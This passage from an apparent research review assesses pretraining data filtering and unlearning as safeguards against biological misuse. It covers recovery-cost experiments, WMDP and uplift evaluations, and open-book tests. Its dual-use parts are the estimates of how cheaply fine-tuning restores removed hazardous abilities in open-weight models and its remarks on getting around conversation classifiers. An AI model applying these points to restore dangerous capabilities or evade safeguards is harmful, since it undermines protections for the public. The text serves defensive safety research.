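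A more general worry is that a capable model could work out what the filter removed. A commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026), a running series of short posts, argued that a model with enough general physics and chemistry could reconstruct hazardous knowledge from first principles, and that preventing this would mean removing the general science or weakening the model's reasoning. A model trained without any beekeeping text might work out from insect biology that a crowded colony needs more room, but it couldn't deduce how long a queen takes to develop, because people learned that by observation. How much a model can reconstruct therefore depends on how much of a task is reasoning and how much is accumulated detail, which differs between subjects.

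Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering would be useful even if a model could reconstruct the knowledge it lacks. The model would have to reason about the subject at length in writing, which would give a monitoring system far more evidence of the user's intent than a short, fluent answer would.

### The U-shaped conjecture

Many of these concerns become more serious if larger models learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford think "U-shaped" scaling is possible, where performance on the removed subject first falls further behind the baseline as models grow, then catches up as the larger models learn from missed examples.

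A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose developers train each model on 20 tokens per parameter, 0.1% of the text is about beekeeping, and the filter catches 99% of the beekeeping text. Suppose also that a model with 1 billion parameters needs a billion tokens about beekeeping before it can manage a hive, and that this requirement halves each time the model grows tenfold.

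| Model size (parameters) | Beekeeping tokens before filtering | Tokens the filter misses | Tokens needed for the skill | Which models have the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 million | 0.2 million | 1,000 million | Neither |
| 10 billion | 200 million | 2 million | 500 million | Neither |
| 100 billion | 2,000 million | 20 million | 250 million | Baseline only |
| 1 trillion | 20,000 million | 200 million | 125 million | Both |

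The amount of missed text grows with the training collection, while the amount needed to learn the skill shrinks, so the filter eventually fails even though its recall never changes. In this example, tests on the two smaller models would not show whether filtering works, because even the baseline can't manage a hive. At 100 billion parameters, filtering would look like a complete success. The sizes in the table can't be used to predict what happens in actual models, because real skills don't appear at a single threshold and nobody knows how quickly the amount of text needed falls.

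The compute penalty might not reveal the turning point either. At a trillion parameters, the unfiltered baseline has trained on 100 times as much beekeeping text as the filtered model and probably predicts such text much better. The penalty could therefore keep growing after the filtered model had acquired the skill.

The evidence for the conjecture is indirect. In the poisoning experiments, the number of documents needed stayed about the same as the training collection grew, so a filter with a fixed miss rate would eventually let enough of them through. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from even minimal exposure. One of its scenarios was imperfect data curation, which is similar to a filter missing some documents. But it studied fine-tuning and changes in behaviour,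 so it doesn't show that larger models pick up technical skills from a few stray pages of pretraining text. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring hidden facts, which also fits the conjecture, but that comparison covers only two models.

The two scaling studies are limited evidence against the conjecture. In both, filtering grew steadily more effective with no sign of a reversal. Rathi and Radford's filter made real mistakes, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues went up to 5 billion, but they labelled text by its source, so every paper in the virology collection counted as virology. Their filtered models trained on nothing from the removed collections and could learn about those subjects only from the general text. Their trend up to 5 billion parameters is therefore little evidence about the effect of missed examples. They also ran a test with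 missing labels, but at only one model size.

For gradient routing, the available evidence points the other way, since SGTM's leakage fell as models grew. But that trend covers only models of 8 to 64 million parameters, and a frontier model is thousands of times larger.

A direct test would train models of several sizes with the same miss rate and measure both loss and performance on tasks in the removed subject. The largest size would need to be one at which the baseline can do those tasks. The test would also need a version with no missed text, to separate what the models learned from misses from what they learned from related subjects.

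### An account from a frontier developer

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company decided against relying on filtering text about chemical and biological weapons out of training data. Wei granted that a model that knows little about a dangerous subject can't help much with it, even if someone steals its weights or gets past its refusals. But Anthropic found that removing only text directly related to these weapons had relatively small effects on the model's abilities in the area, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei wrote that more research might have improved those results, but would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists.

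Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more research with tools instead of relying on what they have learned. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen conversations, which it can update when someone finds a way around them. Wei added that the balance between filtering and classifiers might be different for subjects with few legitimate uses.

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but argued that it left out too much to settle the question. O'Brien asked how much the dangerous abilities had fallen compared with related, legitimate knowledge, whether the filter was a simple blocklist or a pipeline with several stages, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless text on related topics. In O'Brien's own experiments, adding general biology text had prevented most of the damage to legitimate knowledge. O'Brien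 also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or had a model carry out longer tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

The answers would help explain why the two groups reached such different conclusions. Wei's description fits learning from related text somewhat better than learning from missed examples. If missed examples had been the main problem, a broader filter should have clearly helped, because it would have caught more of them. Broader filtering gave mixed results, which suggests that general biology and chemistry text contributed to the ability, as the commenter on O'Brien's post feared. But general biology was not enough for the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, which scored close to chance on questions about hazardous biology while doing about as well as the baseline on ordinary biology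 exams.

Larger models may be better at extending what they know, which would explain both findings. But the difference could also come from the filters or the tests. A multiple-choice score can fall to chance when a model lacks specific facts, while a longer task may let the model compensate for the missing facts. Wei published no figures, so we can't tell how large the "relatively small" effect was or whether the filtered model's loss on the subject was high.

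The two also judged filtering by different standards. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private and can screen every conversation, so a filter has to add to the protections it already has. O'Brien was mainly concerned with models whose weights anyone can download, where such screening is easy to remove. O'Brien suggested that a company like Anthropic train two versions of a model, giving most users the filtered one and registered scientists one trained further on the removed text.

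By autumn 2026 O'Brien had become more pessimistic about downloadable models too, and worried that *Deep Ignorance* had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. O'Brien still thought filtering had kept the models from learning the subject in pretraining, but was concerned that an attacker could later train the model on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. O'Brien thought aggressive filtering might work for a time, but expected it to stop working as models became more capable.

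## How much further training brings the removed ability back?

Anyone with a model's weights can train the model on the text its developer removed. This attack is one reason O'Brien became less hopeful about downloadable models. Researchers also use it to measure the recovery cost, which is the data, compute or money needed to bring an altered model back to the baseline on the removed subject. Two models with the same loss can have different recovery costs.

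Suppose two models predict beekeeping text badly, one because it never trained on the subject and the other because an unlearning method disrupted the internal signals that carried its knowledge to the output. Most of what the second model learned is still in its parameters, so further training that repairs the signals restores many facts together, including some absent from the new training text. The first model has to learn each fact from the text. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who concluded that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, so a few relevant examples can revive them.

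### Recovery after unlearning

Shilov and colleagues measured how much further training it took to restore biology performance in their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models. They trained each altered model on equal amounts of biology and other text, letting every parameter change, until its loss on biology matched the baseline's. The model treated with RMU, the unlearning method, needed 13 million biology tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. The SGTM model, with its biology parameters deleted, needed 92 million, as did a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science.

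General weakness doesn't seem to explain SGTM's slow recovery. The model was slightly worse than the filtered ones on general text, and a worse model may also relearn more slowly. To check this, the researchers retrained earlier snapshots of the filtered models, taken when their loss on general text was the same as SGTM's. SGTM still took about as long to recover as the model filtered for biology alone.

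The medical models of Rathi and Radford show the same pattern. Token removal took 13 times as many tokens of further training to undo as RMU. Loss masking took 3 times as many and document filtering only 1.5 times as many, although the RMU model had started with a much higher loss. For each model, the researchers chose the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that restored the removed ability fastest.

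The amount of training a model needs to recover means little without its starting loss, as the small difference between RMU and document filtering shows. The document-filtered model had missed much of the medical text, but it recovered almost as quickly as the RMU model, which had once learned all of it. The document-filtered model had less to learn, since its compute penalty was about 30, compared with 7,000 for token removal. Quick recovery is good evidence of suppression when the starting loss is very high, because so little training is unlikely to have taught the whole subject, but when the starting loss is moderate it may only mean that the model had little left to learn.

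MaxEnt, another unlearning method, has the same weakness as RMU. In their experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues trained each altered model for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each removed topic. For MaxEnt, this raised the compute ratio on those topics (the fraction of the baseline's training run needed to reach the same loss) from 0.84 to 0.98, closing about nine tenths of the gap to the baseline. The ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.87 for data filtering and from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM, closing about four tenths of the gap for both. On real specialist text, further training also reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

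### Teaching a fact or eliciting it

All of these experiments trained the models on the removed subject and then tested them on more text about it. Some of the fall in loss comes from what the models learned from the new text, and some may come from old knowledge becoming usable again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two. An attacker trains the model on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then asks it about other facts from the same collection, which nobody could guess from the ones used in training.

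For beekeeping, the training facts might include how many days a queen takes to develop, and the test facts might include the temperature at which bees keep their brood. Knowing one doesn't help with the other. If the model reliably answers the test questions after this training, it must have had those facts in its weights already.

The attack recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning on information from pretraining. A model that originally answered 80% of the questions correctly would get back to about 70%. The unlearning methods had mostly made the information harder to reach. Deeb and Roger also tried removing information that a model had learned through extra fine-tuning, as some unlearning studies do. Their results suggest that such tests can make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

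A well-filtered model should fail this test, because training on half the facts would not teach it the other half. The test is therefore better evidence about removal than a return of the loss. It is easier to build from separate facts than from a skill such as diagnosing a hive, where practice on one case helps with the next. A developer assessing danger also needs to know how much training it takes in total to bring the ability back, because someone planning misuse doesn't care whether that training revived the knowledge or taught it.

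### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues tested recovery in larger filtered models, using exam questions instead of loss. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, including a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist text. Their blocklist had about 6,000 terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers. The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage and 9.4% from the final stage. The weak filter removed only 5% from the final stage, because it also used a classifier and kept the documents classified as harmless. The researchers repeated a little of the text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

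The baseline answered about half of the biology questions in WMDP correctly, but always choosing the longest answer would get 46%. The researchers therefore made two stricter tests. The first dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second had 1,076 questions and didn't show the model the list of options. Instead, software compared the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own.

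The filtered models scored at about chance when they weren't shown the list of options. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the baseline but better than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that redirects a model's internal activity on hazardous text. By that measure, unlearning looked more thorough than filtering.

Further training reversed the order. The researchers trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, in two passes through a collection of papers like those behind the exam questions. This was more training than any earlier attack they compared had used. The circuit-broken models returned to the baseline's scores after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably below the baseline at the end.

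O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no specialist biology texts. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't improve. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the new text could hardly have taught the models the answers, so this is strong evidence for the difference between suppressed and absent knowledge.

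A failed experiment in the same paper suggests that exam scores can overstate how much knowledge a model has regained. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the biology papers with deliberate errors, hoping that false information would make the true facts harder to learn later. But training on the rewritten papers often raised the filtered models' scores. False papers shouldn't teach correct answers, so they suspect that the models had become familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit hints in the questions. Some of the improvement after training on the real papers may have the same cause.

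### From ratios to dollars

Unlearning studies usually compare safeguards by ratio, and by that standard SGTM is seven times as robust as RMU. An attacker pays the absolute cost, which can be tiny in both cases. SGTM's 92 million biology tokens came with an equal amount of other text, making 184 million tokens. That is 5% of the Wikipedia text that the model originally trained on, or about 3.6% of the original run, because the run went over some of the text again. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so recovery took

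6 × 254 million × 184 million ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

An H100, a chip that many companies use to train AI models, could do this in about 14 minutes, and RMU's share of the work in about 2 minutes. Each would cost less than a dollar. These estimates assume that the chip runs at 34% of its peak speed and rents for 4 dollars an hour. Both assumptions come from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The larger experiments would also be cheap on the same assumptions.

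| Altered model | Further training (tokens) | Operations | Approximate cost | Back at the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, 254 million parameters | 26 million | 4 × 10¹⁶ | $0.13 | Yes, in loss |
| SGTM, 254 million parameters | 184 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | $0.93 | Yes, in loss |
| Deep Ignorance filter, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | $42 | No, in exam scores |
| Protein filter, 3 billion parameters | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | $47 to $79 | Yes, in loss |

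Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than 100 dollars, based on about 10 hours on a slightly newer chip. That estimate covers only the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, which left the models below the baseline. Full recovery would cost more, but nobody has measured how much.

The figures also leave out the work of finding suitable text and setting up the training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them, and that this kind of retraining has historically taken time and skill. Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, could make that skill easier to get. If so, the protection from filtering would depend more on how hard the data is to get.

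### Protein and genome models

The protein experiments in the table come from Maiwald and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Protein language models train on chains of amino acids, written as letters. The training program hides some letters, and the model predicts them from the letters on both sides. The group trained models using ESM-2, a widely used design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins and barely changed it on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, as it did in the studies of text.

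The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the removed proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. For the largest model, matching the loss took 12 to 20 hours on one H100. The range is wide because they tested that model at only four points during retraining. They conclude that filtering is moderately effective but does not stop an attacker who has a modest budget and the relevant data.

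The researchers also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on a protein, checking the predictions against laboratory measurements. The largest model regained its average accuracy on viral proteins after about 5 to 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, although it didn't fully recover on every set of measurements. After the same further training on laboratory data, the recovered and unfiltered models were almost equally accurate. The protein study is therefore stronger evidence that an ability returned than a study of loss alone would be.

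Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested Evo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts DNA sequences. Its developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including people, out of its training data. Wei and colleagues trained the model further on most species in one viral genus and measured its perplexity on a species they had held back. Within 50 training steps, which took 0.72 hours on an H100 GPU, perplexity on that species fell to about the same level as on harmless DNA from the original training data.

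The model improved much less when a whole genus was held back from the further training. In one viral family, average perplexity on the missing genus fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps but was still higher than on harmless DNA. In another family, perplexity on the missing genus hadn't fallen significantly after 2,000 steps.

Species in the same genus are so similar that training on some teaches a model a lot about the rest, so the quick recovery on a missing species doesn't show that Evo 2 already contained information about that species. Wei and colleagues didn't find the result surprising. The test with a missing genus comes closer to Deeb and Roger's condition that a model shouldn't be able to infer the test facts from the training facts. Transfer was weak in that test, which suggests that filtering had kept much of the information out.

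Evo 2's predictions about mutations also improved. Their average correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 hours of further training on an H100. That is still weak, but close to the result for ESM-2, whose training data included viruses. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the ability lost to filtering returned.

Wei and colleagues then trained a linear probe on Evo 2's internal activity, without changing the model's weights, to predict the measured effects of mutations. The probe did about as well as a model trained without filtering, although Evo 2's own predictions had been close to useless. Evo 2's poor output was therefore a misleading guide to what could be predicted from its internal activity.

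The probe doesn't show that Evo 2 had already learned about viruses, because the probe itself learned something about them from the 5,600 measured mutations in viral proteins it was trained on. Much of the useful internal activity may also reflect how proteins work in general. Maiwald and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained their largest filtered model on laboratory data from non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Improvement after further training can therefore partly be a general gain in skill, and detecting this requires giving the baseline the same training.

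### Why the verdicts differ

*Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as tamper-resistant, while the protein study presents it as easy to undo, yet the two attacks used similar amounts of compute. The papers disagree partly because they use different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with safeguards that had failed within several hundred steps of further training, and counted it as resistant if the model stayed below the baseline after 300 million tokens. They hoped it would be enough against "data-scarce actors", but didn't expect it to withstand unlimited amounts of good text. Maiwald and colleagues asked what full recovery would cost, and 80 dollars would deter hardly anyone who already had the data.

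The results also differ, since the protein model's loss recovered fully and the language model's exam scores did not. The training data is probably an important reason. Maiwald and colleagues retrained their models on the same roughly 435,000 viral sequences they had removed. O'Brien and colleagues retrained theirs on about 24,000 papers, but their filter had removed more than 8% of a collection of over 400 million documents. Many of those documents would not have helped with the exam, but the retraining used only a tiny part of the missing text.

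Protein sequences are also convenient for an attacker to train on. Maiwald and colleagues point out that most of the relevant ones are public, and that this may not be true of other kinds of data. Sequences come in a standard form, whereas knowledge of a practical subject such as beekeeping is spread over manuals, papers and forum posts, and some of it may never have been written down. The same 80 dollars of compute could therefore restore all of the removed ability in one subject and very little of it in another.

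### Recovery in larger models

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to recover, whichever method had removed the subject. The share fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's relative advantage over RMU grew with model size.

Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for loss on proteins, where larger models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover. They had expected larger models to recover from less data. The larger models improved more with each training step, but filtering had left them further behind.

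These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies scaled the original training text differently. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on about 315 billion tokens. When the protein results are converted from compute to tokens, recovery takes 0.3 to 0.4 billion tokens at 150 million parameters and 0.8 to 1.3 billion at 3 billion parameters. The larger model has 20 times as many parameters, but its recovery takes only about two to five times as many tokens. If the original training text had grown in proportion to the model, the share of it needed for recovery would have fallen here too.

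The cost in dollars can rise even as the share falls, because larger models need more compute per token. At SGTM's share of 3.6%, restoring a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train would cost about $120,000. The actual cost would probably be lower, because the share seems to fall as models get larger and a dangerous subject would usually make up less of the training text than biology does of Wikipedia.

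Roland and colleagues used the same amount of retraining text at every model size, which may explain why removal seems to become more robust with scale in GRAM's experiments. They took 512 sequences from each removed subject, about half a million tokens, and trained the model on them for up to 200 passes. For the smallest model, with 50 million parameters, the sample was more than a fifth as much text as the baseline had trained on in that subject. For the largest, with 5 billion, it was about 0.2%. The same small sample would probably close less of the gap to the baseline in a larger model, even if an attacker with proportionally more text could restore the ability equally well at both sizes.

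Roland and colleagues say that this budget represents a limited attacker and that more data or compute should partly restore the ability even in filtered models. Half a million tokens is less than two thick textbooks. An attacker who could find that much text about a subject could probably find much more, unless the subject were very obscure or the text hard to get.

### What counts as recovered

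Most measurements of recovery in language models track how much training is needed to match the baseline's loss. If ability lags behind loss in retrained models, as it did in OLMoE, regaining the ability would take more training than matching the loss.

An attacker who wanted only one technique could need less further training. If beekeeping were the removed subject, for example, training on a few chapters about swarms might teach the model how to prevent swarming while barely changing its average loss on beekeeping text.

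In the protein study, the training needed for recovery varied widely within one subject. The model with 650 million parameters needed 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations to match the baseline's loss on the group of viral proteins that recovered most slowly. On two other groups, it had already caught up at the first test, after at most 0.6 × 10¹⁸. Its average accuracy in predicting mutations returned after 0.6 to 1.2 × 10¹⁸. The study's highest cost, 47 to 79 dollars for the largest model, is for the slowest group, so an attacker interested in another group might pay much less.

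## Which tests beyond loss would show that an ability is gone?

Retraining changes a model, so the amount of retraining needed to restore an ability is weak evidence of what the model can do on the day of its release. Evaluators have to test that directly by giving the model tasks in the removed subject and grading the results. Some tests are exams that software can grade in minutes, while others take groups of people two days. Failing any of these tests is evidence of a missing ability only if a similar model trained on the subject would have passed.

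Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model and how it was tested.) A rule-out test can be fairly easy. A model that doesn't know what a queen cell is can't run an apiary without help, so failing a simple quiz shows that it lacks the ability, though passing wouldn't show that it has it. A rule-in test has to be much harder, because passing should mean that the model can do the real work. Showing that an ability is gone means ruling it out, so even simple tests have some value.

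### Multiple-choice questions

The usual test is WMDP, but some of its biology questions can be guessed from the answer options alone. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice what random guessing would give. All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, and the stricter 868-question test leaves those out.

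| Model (6.9 billion parameters) | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter (blocklist only) | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter (blocklist, then a classifier in the last stage) | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Filtering lowered scores even on the guessable questions, which suggests that some knowledge of a subject helps in guessing which option looks right.

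On the other 868 questions, the filtered models scored nine or ten points above chance, but most of that margin may come from guessing rather than leftover knowledge. The three models shown only the options got between 27% and 34% of these questions right, as calculated from the published figures. Those models were much larger and may be better guessers, so the comparison is rough. Another experiment also supports the guessing explanation. When O'Brien and colleagues altered the filtered models' internal activity to draw out correct answers, multiple-choice scores rose but scores on questions without visible options did not. They suspect that the alteration taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

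A model can also score low because the filter happened to remove most of the exam-like text, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, researchers trained the baseline and the weak-filter model on about 99,000 exam-style documents, after using the blocklist to remove biology research from them. Both models gained about two points and the gap between them stayed near ten, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

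### Reading a score that is close to chance

Chen and colleagues reported that filtering cut a model's performance on WMDP questions by 33%. The accuracy itself fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The larger figure comes from counting only the margin above the 25% that random guessing would give:

relative score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67.

The filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Measuring from chance is reasonable, since a model that guessed every answer would still get a quarter of the questions right. But accuracy fell by about three percentage points. If we assume that a model either can answer a question or guesses at random among four options, the share it can answer without guessing is (accuracy − 25%) / 75%. That share was only 11.6% for the unfiltered model and 7.7% for the filtered one.

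A small margin also makes the percentage uncertain. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy as ±0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%. Shortcuts can also make the reduction in knowledge look smaller than it was. If 3 of the 8.7 points came from shortcuts that survived filtering, the part that came from knowledge fell by half, from 5.7 points to 2.8.

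The 33% figure comes from one filter at one threshold. The researchers also added a second classifier, which had scored best at recognising harmful documents, to check what the first one flagged. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the model trained on the unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ from the synthetic documents used to test the classifiers. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model trained on the data it filters.

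### Answers without options

Taking away the list of options removes many of the shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues did this with a completion test, which scores the probability of each answer separately. They had to drop 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. Like loss, completion scores depend on wording, so a model that knows a fact but would phrase it differently can get the question wrong.

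Free answers avoid this, but someone has to grade them. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two open-weight models, OpenAI reports using its o1-preview model to grade long answers about biological threats, after checking the grader's agreement with a biosecurity expert. Anthropic used human experts to grade answers to 33 questions on biological weapons. Opus 4 beat the human experts' answers on 17 of them, compared with 18 for an earlier model, and Anthropic called the test unreliable because of the human grading.

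Even with perfect grading, 33 questions would be too few to measure a partial removal. A score of 17 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 69%, so the test could easily miss a drop in that rate from 52% to 40% caused by filtering.

Refusals are another problem with free answers, because a model that declines to answer gets no marks even if it knows the subject. Both companies therefore also test "helpful-only" versions, which haven't been trained to refuse. But on one of Anthropic's virology tasks, the finished models did better than the helpful-only ones, presumably for reasons unrelated to refusal. Anthropic deals with this by testing several versions and giving its decision-makers the best score. A study of filtering would need to do the same, because a filtered model might do badly simply because its later training went less well.

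### Troubleshooting

Questions about why a procedure failed are closer to practical ability than questions about facts. OpenAI adapted 108 such questions from ProtocolQA, an existing multiple-choice set about laboratory procedures, and removed the answer options to make the test harder and more realistic. Each question describes a common published procedure with a serious error added, reports the failed result and asks for the fix. Nineteen scientists with PhDs also took the test, and their median score of 42% was higher than any model's.

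Models may have trained on the published procedures, so OpenAI built a second test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not online. Each procedure has three questions about a realistic mistake. The threshold was 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, and again no model reached it.

Unpublished procedures are good for testing skill, because a model can't succeed by recalling a page. They are less suited to showing what a filter removed. A filter can't delete a procedure that was never in the training text, so a filtered model might fail for reasons unrelated to filtering. Its failure would be strong evidence of the filter's effect if an unfiltered model of the same size did well, because the filtered model would then lack the general understanding that troubleshooting needs.

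Some tests are too easy for judging whether a frontier model is dangerous but still useful for judging a filter. For example, Anthropic considered a set of virology questions with images saturated because even its previous model had beaten the experts' average of 22.1%. A high baseline score helps a study of filtering because it leaves more room for the score to fall.

### Tasks with many steps

Many worrying abilities involve a long series of steps. Anthropic worked with outside biosecurity specialists to build two virology tasks in which a model with software tools had to plan a workflow and write laboratory protocols. The company treated scores below 50% as ruling out the level of ability that concerned it, and scores above 80% as ruling that level in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

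Both figures allow for five attempts. The 83% is based on the best of five, and the 72% is a "pass@5" score, the probability that at least one attempt in five succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@5 = 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

If attempts at a task are independent, a 72% chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) corresponds to a 22% success rate per attempt. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the user can tell a good attempt from a bad one, so a report on filtering should give both.

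Long tasks also magnify small losses of knowledge. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the task 60% of the time. If filtering lowers the rate per step to 80%, completion falls to 11%. The ability looks nearly gone from the overall score, but the model still gets eight steps in ten right, and a moderately skilled person could correct the others. To show that the ability is gone, researchers would have to score each step separately, especially the steps that people find hardest.

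Testers would also have to find out why the model failed. When Anthropic's models failed these long tasks, the company checked whether the cause was poor long-term reasoning, gaps in biological knowledge or trouble using the tools. Only gaps in knowledge would be evidence that a filter had worked, and better software or a stronger model could soon fix the other two problems.

In another set of biology tasks, some models got very high scores by finding the answer in published papers or recalling it from pretraining. Anthropic treated this as a flaw because it wanted to know how well the models would handle new problems. A study of filtering should test for recall from pretraining, so the researchers would want to keep those tasks and turn off the search tool.

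### Trials with people

The most direct test is to give some people a model and others none, then compare their work. For Opus 4, Anthropic asked groups of 8 to 10 people to spend up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans, which averaged 25% without a model, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, so Opus 4 multiplied the score by about 2.5. Anthropic considered a multiple of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

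A trial like this can detect help that exams miss. A model with little knowledge of beekeeping might still help a beginner by asking sensible questions, organising notes and spotting contradictions in a plan. But the trial produces only a written plan, and Anthropic calls such trials much weaker than real-world evidence because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

They also involve few people. The average score was 25% ± 13% without a model and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4. If ±13 is the spread among about nine people, the ratio of 2.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the 2.8 threshold. If it is the standard error of the average, the range is much wider.

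Testing a filter would take at least three groups: one with no model, one with a filtered model and one with an unfiltered model. Suppose people with the unfiltered model scored 63% on average and people with the filtered model scored 50%. With nine people per group and the same spread in scores, the trial would miss this difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 16 people per group, and detecting a difference half as large would take more than 60 per group.

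### When the model can look things up

All of these tests give different results if the model has access to the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each written by an AI model from the abstract of a biology paper. The model being tested received only the question and options in the closed-book version. The open-book version added the abstract, which contained the answer.

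The filtered models scored near chance on the closed-book test. On the open-book test, which gave them an abstract to read, they did almost as well as the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a blog post about the work that the small remaining gap may exist because the baseline could combine the abstract with what it had learned in training. Adding circuit breaking, an unlearning method, made the filtered models fail even with the abstract. But further training removed that protection, and no combination of methods withstood both further training and open-book testing.

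The researchers deliberately made the open-book test easy. They asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially from the abstract, and they always supplied the right abstract. A model that can find a sentence in a paragraph can't necessarily use a 300-page manual to diagnose an unfamiliar problem. It may also fail to choose useful search terms, just as someone who has never heard of queen cells might search for "bumps on honeycomb" and find nothing useful. A more realistic test would give the model a search tool or a whole manual and ask it to solve new cases.

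One argument based on this finding is that filtering is redundant. If a filtered model can use hazardous text that it finds or that a user supplies, the developer still has to prevent this by training the model to refuse or by monitoring its conversations. If those measures work, they would also stop a model that had the knowledge in its weights, so filtering was unnecessary. If they don't work, filtering won't help against anyone who has the documents.

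One reply is that text supplied by a user is easier to catch than knowledge in the weights. In a comment on their post about GRAM, Roland and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model could spot a user giving it large amounts of virology text and intervene before it produced anything dangerous. The user would also have to pay for the model to process perhaps millions of tokens of background reading. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic expects people to keep finding ways around the classifiers that monitor its models' conversations. A filter could then limit the damage when monitoring fails, which answers the argument as long as neither protection is perfect.

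O'Brien and colleagues add that a user who can find the documents could read them, so the model may offer little extra help. This is persuasive for looking up a fact but less so for a long task, where a good adviser helps largely by choosing what to read and applying it to the case. They also see a benefit in models that can use supplied text, because a company could keep sensitive material in a database and give only trusted users access.

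These replies apply mostly to closed models, which already have other protections. Nobody can monitor a model that runs on a user's own computer. For such a model, filtering protects against people who lack the documents or don't know which ones they need, and an open-book test measures what people with the right documents could do.

A study of filtering should run every task both with and without documents. Even a filter that works perfectly might make no difference to a test with search turned on, because the model would look up whatever it lacked. A filtered model that fails without documents but succeeds with them has lost knowledge but kept the ability to use it.

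### Planting an invented procedure

None of these tests shows how much missed text a model needs before it learns a skill. Researchers could measure this with a dose-response experiment, as in medicine, where different groups receive different amounts of a drug. They would train several models, planting a different number of documents about an invented, harmless procedure in each model's training text.

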